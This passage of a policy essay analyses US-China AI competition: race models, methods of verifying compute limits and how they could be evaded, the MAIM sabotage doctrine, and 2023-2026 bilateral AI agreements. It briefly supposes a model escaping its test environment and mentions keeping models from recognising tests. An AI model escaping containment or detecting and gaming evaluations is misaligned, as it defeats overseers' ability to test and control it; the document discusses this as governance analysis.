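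A leader can try to make restraint worth more to the laggard. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a deal in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in exchange. Such a deal can sometimes hold without outside enforcement. But survival stakes make the rewards of being first about as high as they can be, and when those rewards are high, whether the deal holds depends on how far behind the laggard is.

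Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, look more closely at unequal rivals. They measure the winner's advantage, *W*, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the harm from losing control, *C*, which may be greater than the value of winning. In the terms used above, their enmity, *e*, is *W*/(1 + *C*). If the winner takes everything (*W* = 1), *e* is 1 when *C* is 0 and 0.2 when *C* is 4. They could therefore fully accept the survival claim about the prize and still get a low enmity, by treating uncontrolled superintelligence as much worse than subjection to a rival. Compton made the same comparison.

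They assume that a race carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. In an even, winner-take-all contest, their formulas imply that both states race when the cost *C* is below about 1.6, which corresponds to an enmity above 0.39. When *C* is between about 1.6 and 8.9, the states are in a trust game. Above that range, neither would race even if the other did. These figures apply when the states are fairly sure that superintelligence can be built. If they are less sure, the first threshold falls, because racing may not produce it.

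When one state is well ahead, it may pause while the laggard races. Suppose the leader would win 88% of the time if both raced or both paused, and *C* is 2. By the same formulas, the leader is too worried about a disaster to race, whatever its rival does. The laggard races because doing so while the leader pauses raises its chance of winning from 12% to 38%. Roussel and colleagues call this "subversion".

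*Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary draft by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), reaches a related result with a different model. Two states learn about a risky technology over time, and in each period they can use the most powerful version they know how to build, use a weaker but safer one, or wait. If enmity is moderate or the laggard is far behind, the laggard waits. If enmity is high and the laggard is capable, it cuts corners on safety for a chance at the lead, and the shared risk falls if it catches up. The most dangerous gap may therefore be one that China could close only by taking risks. Export controls could create such a gap if they slow China down without putting it out of the race.

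In the model, greater enmity can only raise the risk, while most other conditions can raise or lower it. The paper suggests that Britain would hardly take risks to catch up with a new American weapon, whereas Russia might.

Making a technology safer can also make a disaster more likely, because states that would have held back now use it. At an enmity of 0.3, both states use the most powerful version they can build when the risk per attempt is below about 17%. Between 17% and 20%, a safer outcome is possible, in which the laggard waits. Above 20%, the leader can wait too, and both then settle for a weaker version if the laggard draws level. In the illustration, if *e* = 1 and better safety methods cut *r* from 0.6 to 0.2, an agreement that held now breaks down, and the chance of disaster rises from 2% to 20%. Greater safety raises the danger only over part of the range, and a sufficiently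 safe technology reduces it whatever states do.

*The Manhattan Trap* and *Safety Not Guaranteed* seem to disagree about whether survival stakes rule out restraint, mostly because they address different questions. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman) assumes maximum enmity and asks what that implies about the danger of racing. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford and colleagues) varies enmity and danger separately, and considers only cases where enmity (*e*) is below 1, meaning that a shared disaster is worse than losing.

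Katzke and Futerman's best point is that how bad it would be to lose the race and how likely war and loss of control are can't be separated in practice. An AI able to defeat a nuclear power would increase both. If AI can't defeat a nuclear power, as Fearon argues about nuclear deterrence, both would be lower. Neither paper shows which would change more, and the choice between racing and restraint depends on that.

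### What the models leave out

All of these models treat a state as one person with steady preferences. Roussel and colleagues admit that real decisions come out of "nested games" inside each country, and mention the four-year American presidential term. A president may reject an agreement that would be good for the country because signing it would look weak before an election. China's leaders also have to consider whether the next president will keep the agreement, and Trump's revocation of Biden's AI order gives them reason to doubt it. A country's enmity toward a rival isn't fixed either. Company heads and officials argue over how bad a Chinese lead would be, and some of them benefit if people believe it would be very bad.

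Restraint is harder with more than two participants. If four rivals each had an independent 5% chance of cheating, the chance that at least one cheated would be 19%, more than the 18% that a state with *e* = 1 and *r* = 0.2 could accept. Other countries can reasonably be left out for now, because the United States and China have most of the world's frontier computing power. Leaving out the companies is harder to justify, because they compete with one another inside each country and may race even when their governments would prefer not to.

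Abraham and colleagues also assume that both countries agree on the benefits and the risks. The countries may not, and people disagree most about the risk of a race. Roussel and colleagues base their 15% estimate of that risk on surveys of AI researchers. In data covering more than 2,700 researchers, between 38% and 51% saw at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction or a permanent loss of control, but median forecasts for extinction alone are around 5%. In the illustration, a race risk of 15% makes cheating worthwhile once enmity passes 0.27, and a risk of 5% lowers that threshold to 0.06. Moreover, the surveys covered how AI might turn out, but a government needs to know how much worse the outcome would be in a race than under an agreement.

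Roussel and colleagues believe that fear of losing control is growing and making a moratorium more likely. Their evidence of government action is mostly from 2023 and 2024 and includes Biden's revoked order. Two of the seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. That affiliation might have influenced their choice of evidence, though their mathematics doesn't depend on it.

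In these terms, Aschenbrenner and Tegmark's disagreement over control is a disagreement about *r*. Someone who shared Aschenbrenner's view of what a Chinese victory would mean and Tegmark's view of control would have good reason to want an agreement.

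## Making restraint hold: inspection and threats

A government that thinks second place in AI would end its independence can accept only a small chance that its rival will cheat on an agreement. To be confident that the chance is small, it has to see what the rival is doing. Inspectors could check, but what they learn may help their own country win the race if the agreement fails. Some American strategists expect threats of sabotage to restrain rivals where a treaty could not.

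### What inspectors learn besides compliance

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) argues that arms control is rare because the inspections needed to verify it can make the inspected state less secure. Fear of cheating, the usual explanation, explains too little on this account, because a state can prove that it is complying by letting inspectors in. But inspectors with enough access to catch cheating may also learn how to defeat the inspected state, and their government may then prefer to attack or to build up its own arms. When no amount of access is both sufficient and safe, the two states can't make a deal.

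In the starkest of these examples, Iraq had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, mostly at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the office that guarded him. That office had also hidden the weapons programmes, so inspectors had good reason to go there. But the United States was trying to overthrow Saddam, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. Washington took the obstruction as evidence that Iraq still had something to hide, which contributed to the 2003 invasion.

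In Coe and Vaynman's model, one state could arm in secret while the other watches. Leaving out the discount on future gains, the first state has no reason to cheat in secret as long as

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × *S* ≥ λ × *G* − *k*

Here λ is the chance that a secret effort succeeds in a given period, τ is the chance that the other state detects an effort that hasn't succeeded yet, *G* is what success is worth to the cheat, and *k* is the cost of trying. *S* is what the two states save by avoiding an arms race or a war, and it limits how much the other state can offer as a reward for complying. Suppose λ is 0.1, *S* is 10 and *k* is 1. An 11% chance of detection in each period is then enough to deter cheating if *G* is 30, but the chance has to be 67% if *G* is 80.

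The survival claim makes *G* very large, since a side that cheated successfully would gain lasting power over its rival. It also makes governments more afraid of inspectors. If AI is an ordinary industry, a training method that gives a laboratory a three-month lead is a trade secret, but a government that thinks three months could decide who rules will guard it like a war plan. The survival claim therefore leads each side to demand close inspection of its rival while refusing to be inspected that closely itself.

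High stakes alone don't rule out a deal, though. Coe and Vaynman show that if inspectors learned only whether a state was complying, some level of inspection would support an agreement no matter how tempting it was to cheat. For AI, much depends on whether inspectors can check a data centre without seeing what is valuable inside it.

Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, doubt that this is possible. They compared 24 technologies by how easily outsiders can tell military from civilian uses, and by how widely armies and economies use them. Battleships look nothing like cargo ships, so the naval powers of the 1920s could limit them and check compliance by spying. Civilian nuclear plants can make material for bombs, so inspectors have to go inside, but what they see there reveals little about the rest of a country's forces. Agreements are least likely when outsiders can't tell the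 uses apart and the technology is widely used. They say this "dead zone" includes drones, cyber weapons, motor vehicles, biotechnology and modern space technology. The only agreement they found on any of the five is the Biological Weapons Convention, which has major verification problems. They expect AI to fall into the dead zone too and call the obstacles "insurmountable".

This argument is convincing for military uses of AI, such as targeting software, because an inspector would have to examine the system itself. It is less convincing for training compute, because a limit on the size of training runs could apply to civilian and military models alike. Inspectors would only have to measure how much computing was done, whatever its purpose. But they would still be inside buildings that hold valuable models and customers' data, perhaps including the army's. Vaynman and Volpe suggest that states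 regulate the use of such technologies rather than their possession, but they admit that this allows a response only after the damage is done, which is unacceptable to anyone who thinks the damage would be permanent defeat.

### What inspectors could check

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) describes several ways an agreement to limit compute could fail. New chips could disappear on their way from the factory, old ones could sit in hidden data centres, and operators could misuse chips that inspectors already know about. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates how ready 20 hardware methods are, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) compares technical devices with methods that rely on people. The table draws on all three papers.

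| Method | What it would show | What it would miss | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspecting chip factories and sales | Where new chips go | Chips made before the agreement | Possible now if chipmaking countries admit inspectors |
| Satellite images and power readings | Large data centres | Small or disguised ones, and what the chips are doing | Usable now for rough detection |
| Cloud companies' records | How much compute each customer used | Private data centres, and customers who split their work | Companies already keep them for billing |
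| Devices attached to chips | Whether the work matches the operator's declaration | Undeclared data centres and, for now, clever fakes | Needs research |
| Meters inside chips | How many operations a chip has performed | Chips without meters | Needs years of development |
| Whistleblowers, interviews and spies | Potentially any violation | Whatever loyal staff conceal | Available now, with uncertain results |

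Tracking new chips looks the most practical, because few companies make them. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron produce high-bandwidth memory, and TSMC dominates the advanced packaging that frontier chips need. Koopmanschap and Barten think inspectors could follow every chip from factory to data centre, and that no country could secretly build a plant for frontier chips in the next few years. However, their assessment covers only technical feasibility. China would have to open the factories that make Huawei's chips to inspectors, and it has subsidised those factories partly to escape foreign control.

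Old chips are harder to find. Of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, the research group Epoch AI has traced about 78% to the companies that own them but only 15% to particular data centres. It looked only for large sites and used public sources, so intelligence agencies could do better. Satellites reliably detect data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for some 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) examines whether heat, sound or cameras could reveal a cluster on the seabed.

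A data centre with 10,000 H100s, just small enough to escape the satellites, could perform about 6 × 10^25 operations in half a year if its chips ran at 40% of their top speed on 16-bit numbers. That is six times the level above which the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk. Leading developers now use far larger clusters, so a hidden one of this size wouldn't quickly overtake them, but better training methods would make such a cluster more dangerous each year.

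Cloud companies already record what their customers use. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes that they report it twice a year, calculated as

compute = peak operations per second × share of that speed in use × seconds × number of chips

At the same 40% utilisation, the roughly 760 H100s that a data centre can rent to Chinese companies without a licence would perform about 4.7 × 10^24 operations in half a year, a little under half the European threshold. A company could exceed the threshold by secretly splitting its work among three providers, so the proposal would probably need a system for cloud companies to share information. Even then, a training run of a few months could finish before anyone filed a report.

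The technology is weakest at checking what known chips are doing. Ansari reports that software can recognise AI training with 95% accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic, but nobody has systematically tested it against an operator who disguises the work. Power readings alone can't distinguish AI training from a climate simulation. Baker and colleagues propose devices, vetted by both sides, that would intercept the data passing between chips or measure the chips' power use, then check the result against the operator's declaration. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) suggests recording traffic only where a data centre connects to the outside world. Such methods are meant to confirm a declaration without the operator having to hand over the model. Baker and colleagues expect that states could get round the technical devices until engineers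 make substantial progress.

Monitoring features built into chips might eventually be the least error-prone form of inspection. One proposed meter would take up less than 1% of an H100's area. Ansari cites an estimate that such features would take 18 months to 4 years to develop and another 4 years to become widespread, so even if work began now, they would be widespread in 2032 at the earliest. If powerful AI arrives in the next year or two, as Amodei expects, an agreement will have to work without them.

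*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) is more optimistic. It concludes that states could probably verify many agreements very soon, given political will and some help from the countries under inspection. Ansari finds that the methods a treaty needs most are the least mature. These findings can both be right because crude methods already work. Inspectors can sit beside the machines or make sure that nobody turns them on. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, requires operators to switch off chips whenever inspectors can't be confident about what the chips are doing. But a data centre earns nothing while it is off, and an inspector in the room may learn a great deal that its owner wants to keep secret. Methods that would protect those secrets still need years of work.

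### Could export controls do the job?

The US government already wants to know where American chips go, so an agreement might use the same tools as export control. A chip can prove roughly where it is by answering signals from computers at known places. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within a thousandth of a second means the chip is within 150 kilometres. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) reports that in practice the method is accurate to within tens to hundreds of kilometres, which is usually enough to identify the country. The method could show that a chip had moved from Malaysia to China, but not what it was being used for there.

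Baker and colleagues see a commercial benefit in going further. If exporters could verify how foreign customers used their chips, the United States might replace some bans on whole countries with limits on particular uses, and American companies could sell more. China would get chips, and both governments would get practice in checking whether a limit is being followed.

The same tools could also discredit an agreement. Beijing complained about the H20's security when members of Congress had only proposed location checks. The draft treaty would go further by letting its executive council disable chips remotely, and a Chinese official could reasonably worry that others might learn to do the same. Checks on Nvidia's chips would also leave out Huawei's, so Washington would miss much of China's compute, and Beijing would complain that only one side was being monitored.

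A fair test is whether Washington would accept the same device in its own data centres, reporting to Beijing. It might accept a shared register of chips if the register covered both countries' products and both had examined its design, but it would almost certainly refuse a remote off-switch. Coe and Vaynman suggest a third party that receives the information and reveals only whether a state is complying, but after the CIA infiltrated the inspection teams in Iraq, a suspicious government might refuse that too.

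### What changed between 1946 and 1972

The nuclear powers faced the same difficulty and eventually overcame part of it. Under the Baruch Plan of 1946, nations would have handed their nuclear raw materials and all dangerous nuclear work to an international body. According to Hatz, Cold War tension, excessive secrecy, domestic politics and worries about sovereignty eroded support for the plan. The Soviet Union also had no bomb yet, so if it had stopped work and the agreement had then collapsed, it would have faced a rival that already knew how to build one.

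In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union froze their numbers of long-range missile launchers and, in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, limited their defences against missiles. Each still thought the other threatened its survival. But by then each could destroy the other even after being attacked, and a few hidden missiles would hardly have changed that. Coe and Vaynman argue that a limit of a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a complete ban, because cheating on a ban would shift the balance of power more.

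Checking compliance had also become easier. An American proposal for a missile freeze failed in the 1960s, partly because the Soviet Union used the same rockets and launch sites for its space programme. Washington wanted to inspect both, and Moscow refused. Coe and Vaynman credit satellites with making the 1972 limits possible. Vaynman and Volpe say better satellites did little to help distinguish missiles from space rockets, and stress that the Soviet Union had moved its missiles into underground silos, which looked nothing like spacecraft launch pads. Both developments probably mattered, since the silos set the missiles apart and satellites could count them.

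The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty did not require the United States or the Soviet Union to stop competing. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) argues that the Nixon administration sought advantage as well as disarmament and stability from the treaty.

Where satellites weren't enough, negotiators limited what inspectors could see. Intermediate-range missiles travelled on mobile launchers, so verifying a ban on them required inspectors on the ground. In the early 1980s Washington proposed inspections "anytime anywhere". Moscow rejected the proposal, and American policymakers eventually decided they couldn't accept such inspections either. In later talks the Americans proposed close inspection of a single factory, with a sensor that could detect whether a departing missile was a banned type without revealing the design of the others. The two countries signed a treaty in 1987. The devices that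 Baker and colleagues want for data centres follow the same idea.

AI in 2026 resembles both 1946 and 1972. The United States is ahead, as it was in 1946, and Chinese strategists suspect that limits would keep their country behind. But both countries have nuclear weapons. If Fearon is right that deterrence would survive AGI, they already have the mutual vulnerability that helped make the 1972 accords possible, and each could survive a little cheating by the other. If AI research accelerates as Aschenbrenner expects, however, one hidden training run could matter as much as the first secret bomb.

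States could also make permitted and forbidden uses of AI easier to tell apart, as silos did for missiles. The draft treaty suggests limiting how quickly chips exchange data, so that a data centre could serve users but not train large models.

Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* points out that both sides must be open to a deal before the details of enforcement matter. Uncertainty after a change of leader can help, as Vaynman argues in a 2026 book described in New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"*. Soviet leaders dropped their objections to inspections before the 1987 treaty, after concluding that their generals mainly wanted to hide waste and incompetence.

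### Sabotage in place of an agreement

*Superintelligence Strategy* is by Dan Hendrycks, head of the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, former chair of the NSCAI; and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI. They think states will break any treaty not backed by a threat of force, because armies want the abilities a moratorium would forbid. They expect rivals to restrain each other by threatening sabotage, and call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). The name comes from mutual assured destruction, in which no nuclear power can attack another without being destroyed itself.

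Their reasoning relies on the survival claim. If a rival builds superintelligence and loses control of it, everyone is in danger. If the rival keeps control, it can dictate to everyone else. Either way, a state that sees the project coming has reason to stop it, and could respond in increasingly drastic ways:

1. Spy on the laboratory's messages, staff and buildings.
2. Sabotage it covertly, for instance by having an insider corrupt the training data or making chips fail more often.
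3. Attack it openly with hacking that disables a data centre's cooling or power supply.
4. Strike the data centre or its power station with missiles, which they consider probably unnecessary.
5. Widen the conflict by attacking many data centres or threatening targets unrelated to AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that no AI project could protect itself from attack. Nobody can currently defend an above-ground data centre from hypersonic missiles. An underground one would take three to five times as long to build, raise total spending to hundreds of billions of dollars, and still be vulnerable to hackers and disloyal staff. They conclude that MAIM is already the default situation between AI powers, whether or not governments recognise it.

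Hendrycks and colleagues argue that to maintain restraint through threats of attack, each government would have to know what its rival's laboratories were doing. At most companies, they say, spying would take only a flaw in Slack or the iPhone that was unknown to its maker. Each government would also have to make clear which projects it would attack and by what means, so that nobody mistook a limited attack for the start of a war. Hendrycks and colleagues also want data centres far from cities, tight control over chips to keep them from terrorists and rogue states, and an understanding that neither side will fortify its data centres.

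### Would the threat work?

The historical evidence for this idea is mixed. Stuxnet, a computer worm aimed at Iran's uranium enrichment, shows that governments do sabotage dangerous projects, but Iran had no nuclear weapons with which to retaliate. The United States attacked neither the Soviet nuclear programme nor China's, though it seriously considered crippling China's in the early 1960s. Governments have tolerated rivals' weapons that frightened them at least as much as AI does now, so "default" seems too strong.

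It is also hard to say what should trigger an attack. Under nuclear deterrence, a country retaliates for a strike that everyone can see. Sabotage has to come before superintelligence exists, so it depends on a guess about what a project will become. Hendrycks and colleagues most fear AI that does AI research without people. Companies are approaching this in small steps, partly in data centres that also serve customers, and no single event would show that they had reached it.

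The survival claim makes a hasty attack more likely. Suppose a state values its independence at 1 and puts the expected loss from sabotage, including the risk of war, at 0.05. If sabotage is sure to work, the state gains from it whenever it sees more than a 5% chance that a project would end its independence. At that threshold, 19 out of 20 attacks would hit projects that would not have ended its independence. Hendrycks and colleagues recognise the risk to ordinary data centres, and say the threat of sabotage would let states demand inspections instead of relying on spying alone.

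Attribution is also a problem. Hendrycks and colleagues value covert attacks partly because training runs often turn out unpredictably, which hides the attacker's work. But a country that mistakes sabotage for a software bug has no reason to give up its project, and it may retaliate against an innocent country if it mistakes a real bug for sabotage. They answer that each side's readiness to attack must be common knowledge. That might deter a project from starting, but a laboratory still would not know who caused a particular failure.

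Sabotage also only delays a laboratory, which can keep copies of its models elsewhere and repair its cooling system. If training eventually needs fewer chips, a rival will have to watch and attack more places. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that the stand-off should not last for decades, and hope that it will push states towards verification.

The gravest danger in attacking data centres is retaliation. Katzke and Futerman treat the likelihood of such attacks as a reason not to race. Hendrycks and colleagues count on that likelihood to prevent the race, and would limit the danger by relying on hacking. Their plan works only if the country under attack backs down. A president who had told voters that AI would decide the nation's survival would find it very hard to back down after a rival disabled the country's largest data centre.

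The plan also faces the problem Coe and Vaynman describe. An inspector who confirms that a data centre only serves customers may also learn where its cooling and power lines run, and under MAIM the inspector's government has announced that it might attack them. Saddam kept inspectors away from his palaces for much the same reason. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI systems could do the inspecting and report only whether a project was complying. That would help if both governments trusted the software, but they call the idea speculative.

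## What the United States and China have agreed, 2023 to 2026

Between November 2023 and November 2026, the American and Chinese governments endorsed an international declaration on AI safety, took the same position on nuclear weapons decisions, and agreed to warn each other about AI incidents. None of these commitments is a treaty, and none limits how fast either country may develop AI or how much compute it may use. Throughout this period, American officials insisted that their country had to stay ahead, and the American government kept tightening its controls on chips.

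### From Bletchley to Paris

On 1 November 2023 the United States, China, 26 other countries and the European Union endorsed the Bletchley Declaration at a summit in England. They warned that frontier models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether intended or not. They promised to identify shared risks and develop policies to deal with them, but accepted that each country might do this differently. The declaration was not binding, but it led to further summits and to an international scientific report on AI safety, for which governments including China's nominated experts. Chinese officials attended the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, but did not join the ministers' statement.

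The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tightened its limits on chip exports two weeks before Bletchley. Joe Biden had also just signed his order on AI safety, which he presented as a way for America to lead in using AI and in managing its risks. This mild claim to leadership gave him a reason to sign declarations on safety.

Two weeks after Bletchley, Biden and Xi Jinping met near San Francisco and agreed to hold government talks on AI. The talks took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese objected to American restrictions. The two governments published separate accounts instead of a joint text, and they held no second round. China also set up its third and largest chip fund in May 2024.

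After Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024, both governments reported that the leaders had affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". They published separate statements, but this sentence matches in both, so neither government can easily deny what it accepted. The commitment does not cover AI systems that might detect an attack or advise a president, and the two governments set up no way to verify it. The United States, Britain and France had made the same commitment in 2022, so only China was taking a new position.

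The wider competition continued after the nuclear statement. Three days later, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended a Manhattan Project-style program to develop AGI, and in early December the United States restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory.

In February 2025 China and about 60 other signatories endorsed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI at a summit in Paris. The United States and Britain refused to sign. JD Vance, the American vice president, told the summit that the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". The Paris statement was no more binding than Bletchley and put less emphasis on catastrophic risks. A dislike of international bodies and of regulation in general explains the refusal better than fear of losing the race does, since signing would not have slowed any American laboratory.

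### Beijing and the first talks under Trump

Donald Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) of 17 May announced that he and Xi wanted "a constructive relationship of strategic stability on the basis of fairness and reciprocity". On AI, the two delegations discussed how to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. Three weeks after his "game over" remark, Bessent used the occasion to stress the importance of keeping America's lead. By then, Washington had approved the sale of hundreds of thousands of H200 chips to Chinese companies, but none had arrived.

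The two countries next discussed AI during the eighth round of trade talks, in New York. On 24 September, the Chinese commerce ministry said that Bessent and He Lifeng, a Chinese vice premier, had held their "first dialogue" on AI there, according to Wallstreetcn, a Chinese financial news site. The ministry used that phrase even though the two countries had already held talks in Geneva. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Americans proposed an alert system for AI incidents serious enough to threaten national security.

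The choice of negotiators probably mattered, because Bessent and He could trade concessions on tariffs and minerals, while the diplomats and technical experts in Geneva could not. But neither man specialises in how AI systems fail, so a channel between them might be better for calming a crisis than for working out what a malfunctioning model had done.

### The two texts of September 2026

Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September, and each government then published its own list of results. The White House's wording below comes from The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), and the Chinese wording comes from Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026).

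| Point | White House | Chinese government, in English |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Purpose | To exchange views on "risks and benefits related to SI" | To exchange views on "risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
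| Warning of incidents | "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |
| What to call the technology | The leaders agreed to say "super intelligence" | No such agreement |

The two accounts match in substance, and their wording is so close that officials must have drafted them together. That makes this a firmer commitment than anything from Geneva, but the two governments promised only to exchange views and set up a way to communicate. Xinhua's Chinese text has the same limits and also uses "AI" throughout.

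The disagreement over the name matters little in practice, because the administration uses "super intelligence" for all AI. Trump said that Xi seemed to like the term. Mint's *US-China AI hotline* reports that China's foreign ministry replied only that it "respects the US side's wording", which sounds like a polite refusal to adopt the term.

More seriously, neither text defines an incident. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) adds that it is unclear what the governments would tell each other. Suppose a model at a Chinese laboratory escapes its test environment but harms nobody. A warning might help American laboratories prevent the same failure, but it would also reveal that China had a model able to escape. A government that thinks a few months' lead could decide its future has a strong reason not to give that warning. It would be more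 willing to do so if its model had already attacked an American network, because the United States might otherwise mistake the accident for a deliberate attack. So the channel is most likely to work for accidents that have already affected the other country.

The two armed forces also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". The memorandum might be useful if an AI system caused a military incident, though it wasn't specifically about AI. The same list included the loan of two giant pandas to Atlanta, tariff cuts and drug enforcement.

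The leaders described the results differently. Before the summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave superintelligence "exactly where it is" and that China felt the same way, according to AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). At the White House, Xi said the two countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control. PTI's *Xi-Trump summit advances strategic stability in China-US ties* (2026) reports that his foreign minister, Wang Yi, later said the leaders had agreed to jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI. China's list of eight results does not include that promise.

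American officials also set limits on the dialogue's purpose. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wrote that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to Stan. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes".

### Shenzhen, November 2026

Speaking in New York on 10 November about the next meeting, Bessent said the two sides "expect to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also expected them to discuss how to keep human judgment in command of the technology. These were plans for the talks, and he didn't claim that China had accepted them as commitments.

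Six days later BIS issued its rule on remote access to advanced chips. The rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on the sidelines of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that Trump told Xi their countries would never have a problem while the two of them were running things. Xi spoke of building on recent progress and managing differences.

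The next day, Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He added that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. The evidence for it is therefore an American official's account, whereas China confirmed the Lima nuclear commitment in its own statement.

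China's account of the meeting also omitted the trade truce, chip restrictions, Nvidia and rare earths, according to Emarat Al Youm, an Emirati newspaper. Beijing's silence on a subject therefore means only that China hasn't publicly committed itself, not that the leaders never discussed it or that Bessent was wrong.

Trump gave a second version on 20 November, when he told reporters at the White House that he and Xi had agreed on some "joint guardrails" (Frudd, 2026, *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*). He told a Fox News correspondent that both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes" and would work together on them. Claims that the two countries agreed on "minimum guardrails" go further, because that phrase suggests a list of shared standards that neither may fall below, and Trump named no standards. Bessent's account of human involvement is the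 only specific content anyone in the administration has given.

Even that is vague. Bessent first spoke of "any military decisions", then of "major military actions", and later in the interview of not launching a "major military operation" without a human. Under the narrowest of these, a general could approve an offensive and let AI choose every target in it. A person could also be "involved" by clicking a button to approve a machine's recommendation, with only seconds to think. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that commanders under pressure could come to rely on such recommendations unless someone clearly defines which decisions humans must make. He also said the Chinese army wants AI so it can act faster than its adversaries.

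The American army also wants speed. On 30 September Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones, according to Frudd. The command could follow a rule requiring human approval, but slow approvals would defeat much of its purpose. Inspectors would also find the rule very hard to check, because the same targeting software can run with or without a person approving the targets.

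### What Trump said about winning

In his speech at the APEC summit, Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" superintelligence and would not allow it. He called the technology "almost completely good", with "some bad elements" that required care. According to Interfax-Ukraine, which translated much of the speech, he also said that Americans had just invented superintelligence and that it was the greatest technological transformation since the Industrial Revolution.

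The speech is mostly about economic growth. Trump did not say in these passages that a country would lose its independence if it fell behind. He came closer at the White House on 20 November, when he told reporters, "But whoever wins SI wins. Remember that." This could equally mean military dominance or the sales and profits that go to the leading country. He said he would accept only "reasonable" regulation because he did not want to "destroy trillions of dollars of value".

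He saw no contradiction between winning and "joint guardrails", which he announced at the same press conference. Bessent explained on CNBC that these were "two very different" matters, a race in which America "must stay ahead" and an agreement on human involvement that had "nothing to do with competition". He also argued that American laboratories had to remain at the frontier because they were the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

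This separation makes some agreements easier, because an official can sign them without seeming to concede anything in the race. It also rules out any agreement that would affect which country is ahead.

### What proved possible

The subjects of the talks can be ranked fairly clearly by level of agreement, from those on which both governments published identical wording to those on which they reached no agreement.

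| Subject | Firmest result | Would it slow AI development? |
|---|---|---|
| Human control of nuclear weapons decisions | Matching sentences from both governments, November 2024 | No |
| Warning each other of AI incidents | Matching texts, September 2026, with no definition of an incident | No |
| Human involvement in major military decisions | Bessent's account, November 2026 | No, though it could slow the use of AI in war |
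| Methods of testing models before release | Bessent's expectation that the two sides would exchange them | Slightly, if laboratories then tested more |
| Limits on development or compute | None | Yes |

The firmest agreements are those that require the two governments to give up the least. Neither wants a machine to start a nuclear war, and neither gains much by leaving its rival to guess about an accident. Agreements on these subjects do not require inspectors to enter a data centre. Coe and Vaynman's theory would predict this pattern, since a country would gain little by breaking these promises.

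Exchanging testing methods is difficult because a test that shows whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon also shows the model's developer which abilities it still lacks. The two sides could probably share general procedures, such as how many attempts to give a model or how to keep it from recognising a test, while keeping dangerous questions and results secret. Laboratories would benefit from sharing these procedures even if relations between the governments later broke down.

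Li Yan, who heads an institute for technology and cybersecurity at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a Beijing think tank, proposed expanding the dialogue in a commentary for the Hong Kong outlet HK01. Li suggested that the two countries define red lines for highly dangerous behaviour as well as warn each other of incidents, and raised the possibility of jointly controlling the pace of development. However, Li also called the situation a prisoner's dilemma in which nobody will pause alone, and objected to countries using core technology as a bargaining chip. If the Chinese government shared this view, it would probably ask for looser chip controls in return for any limit on development.

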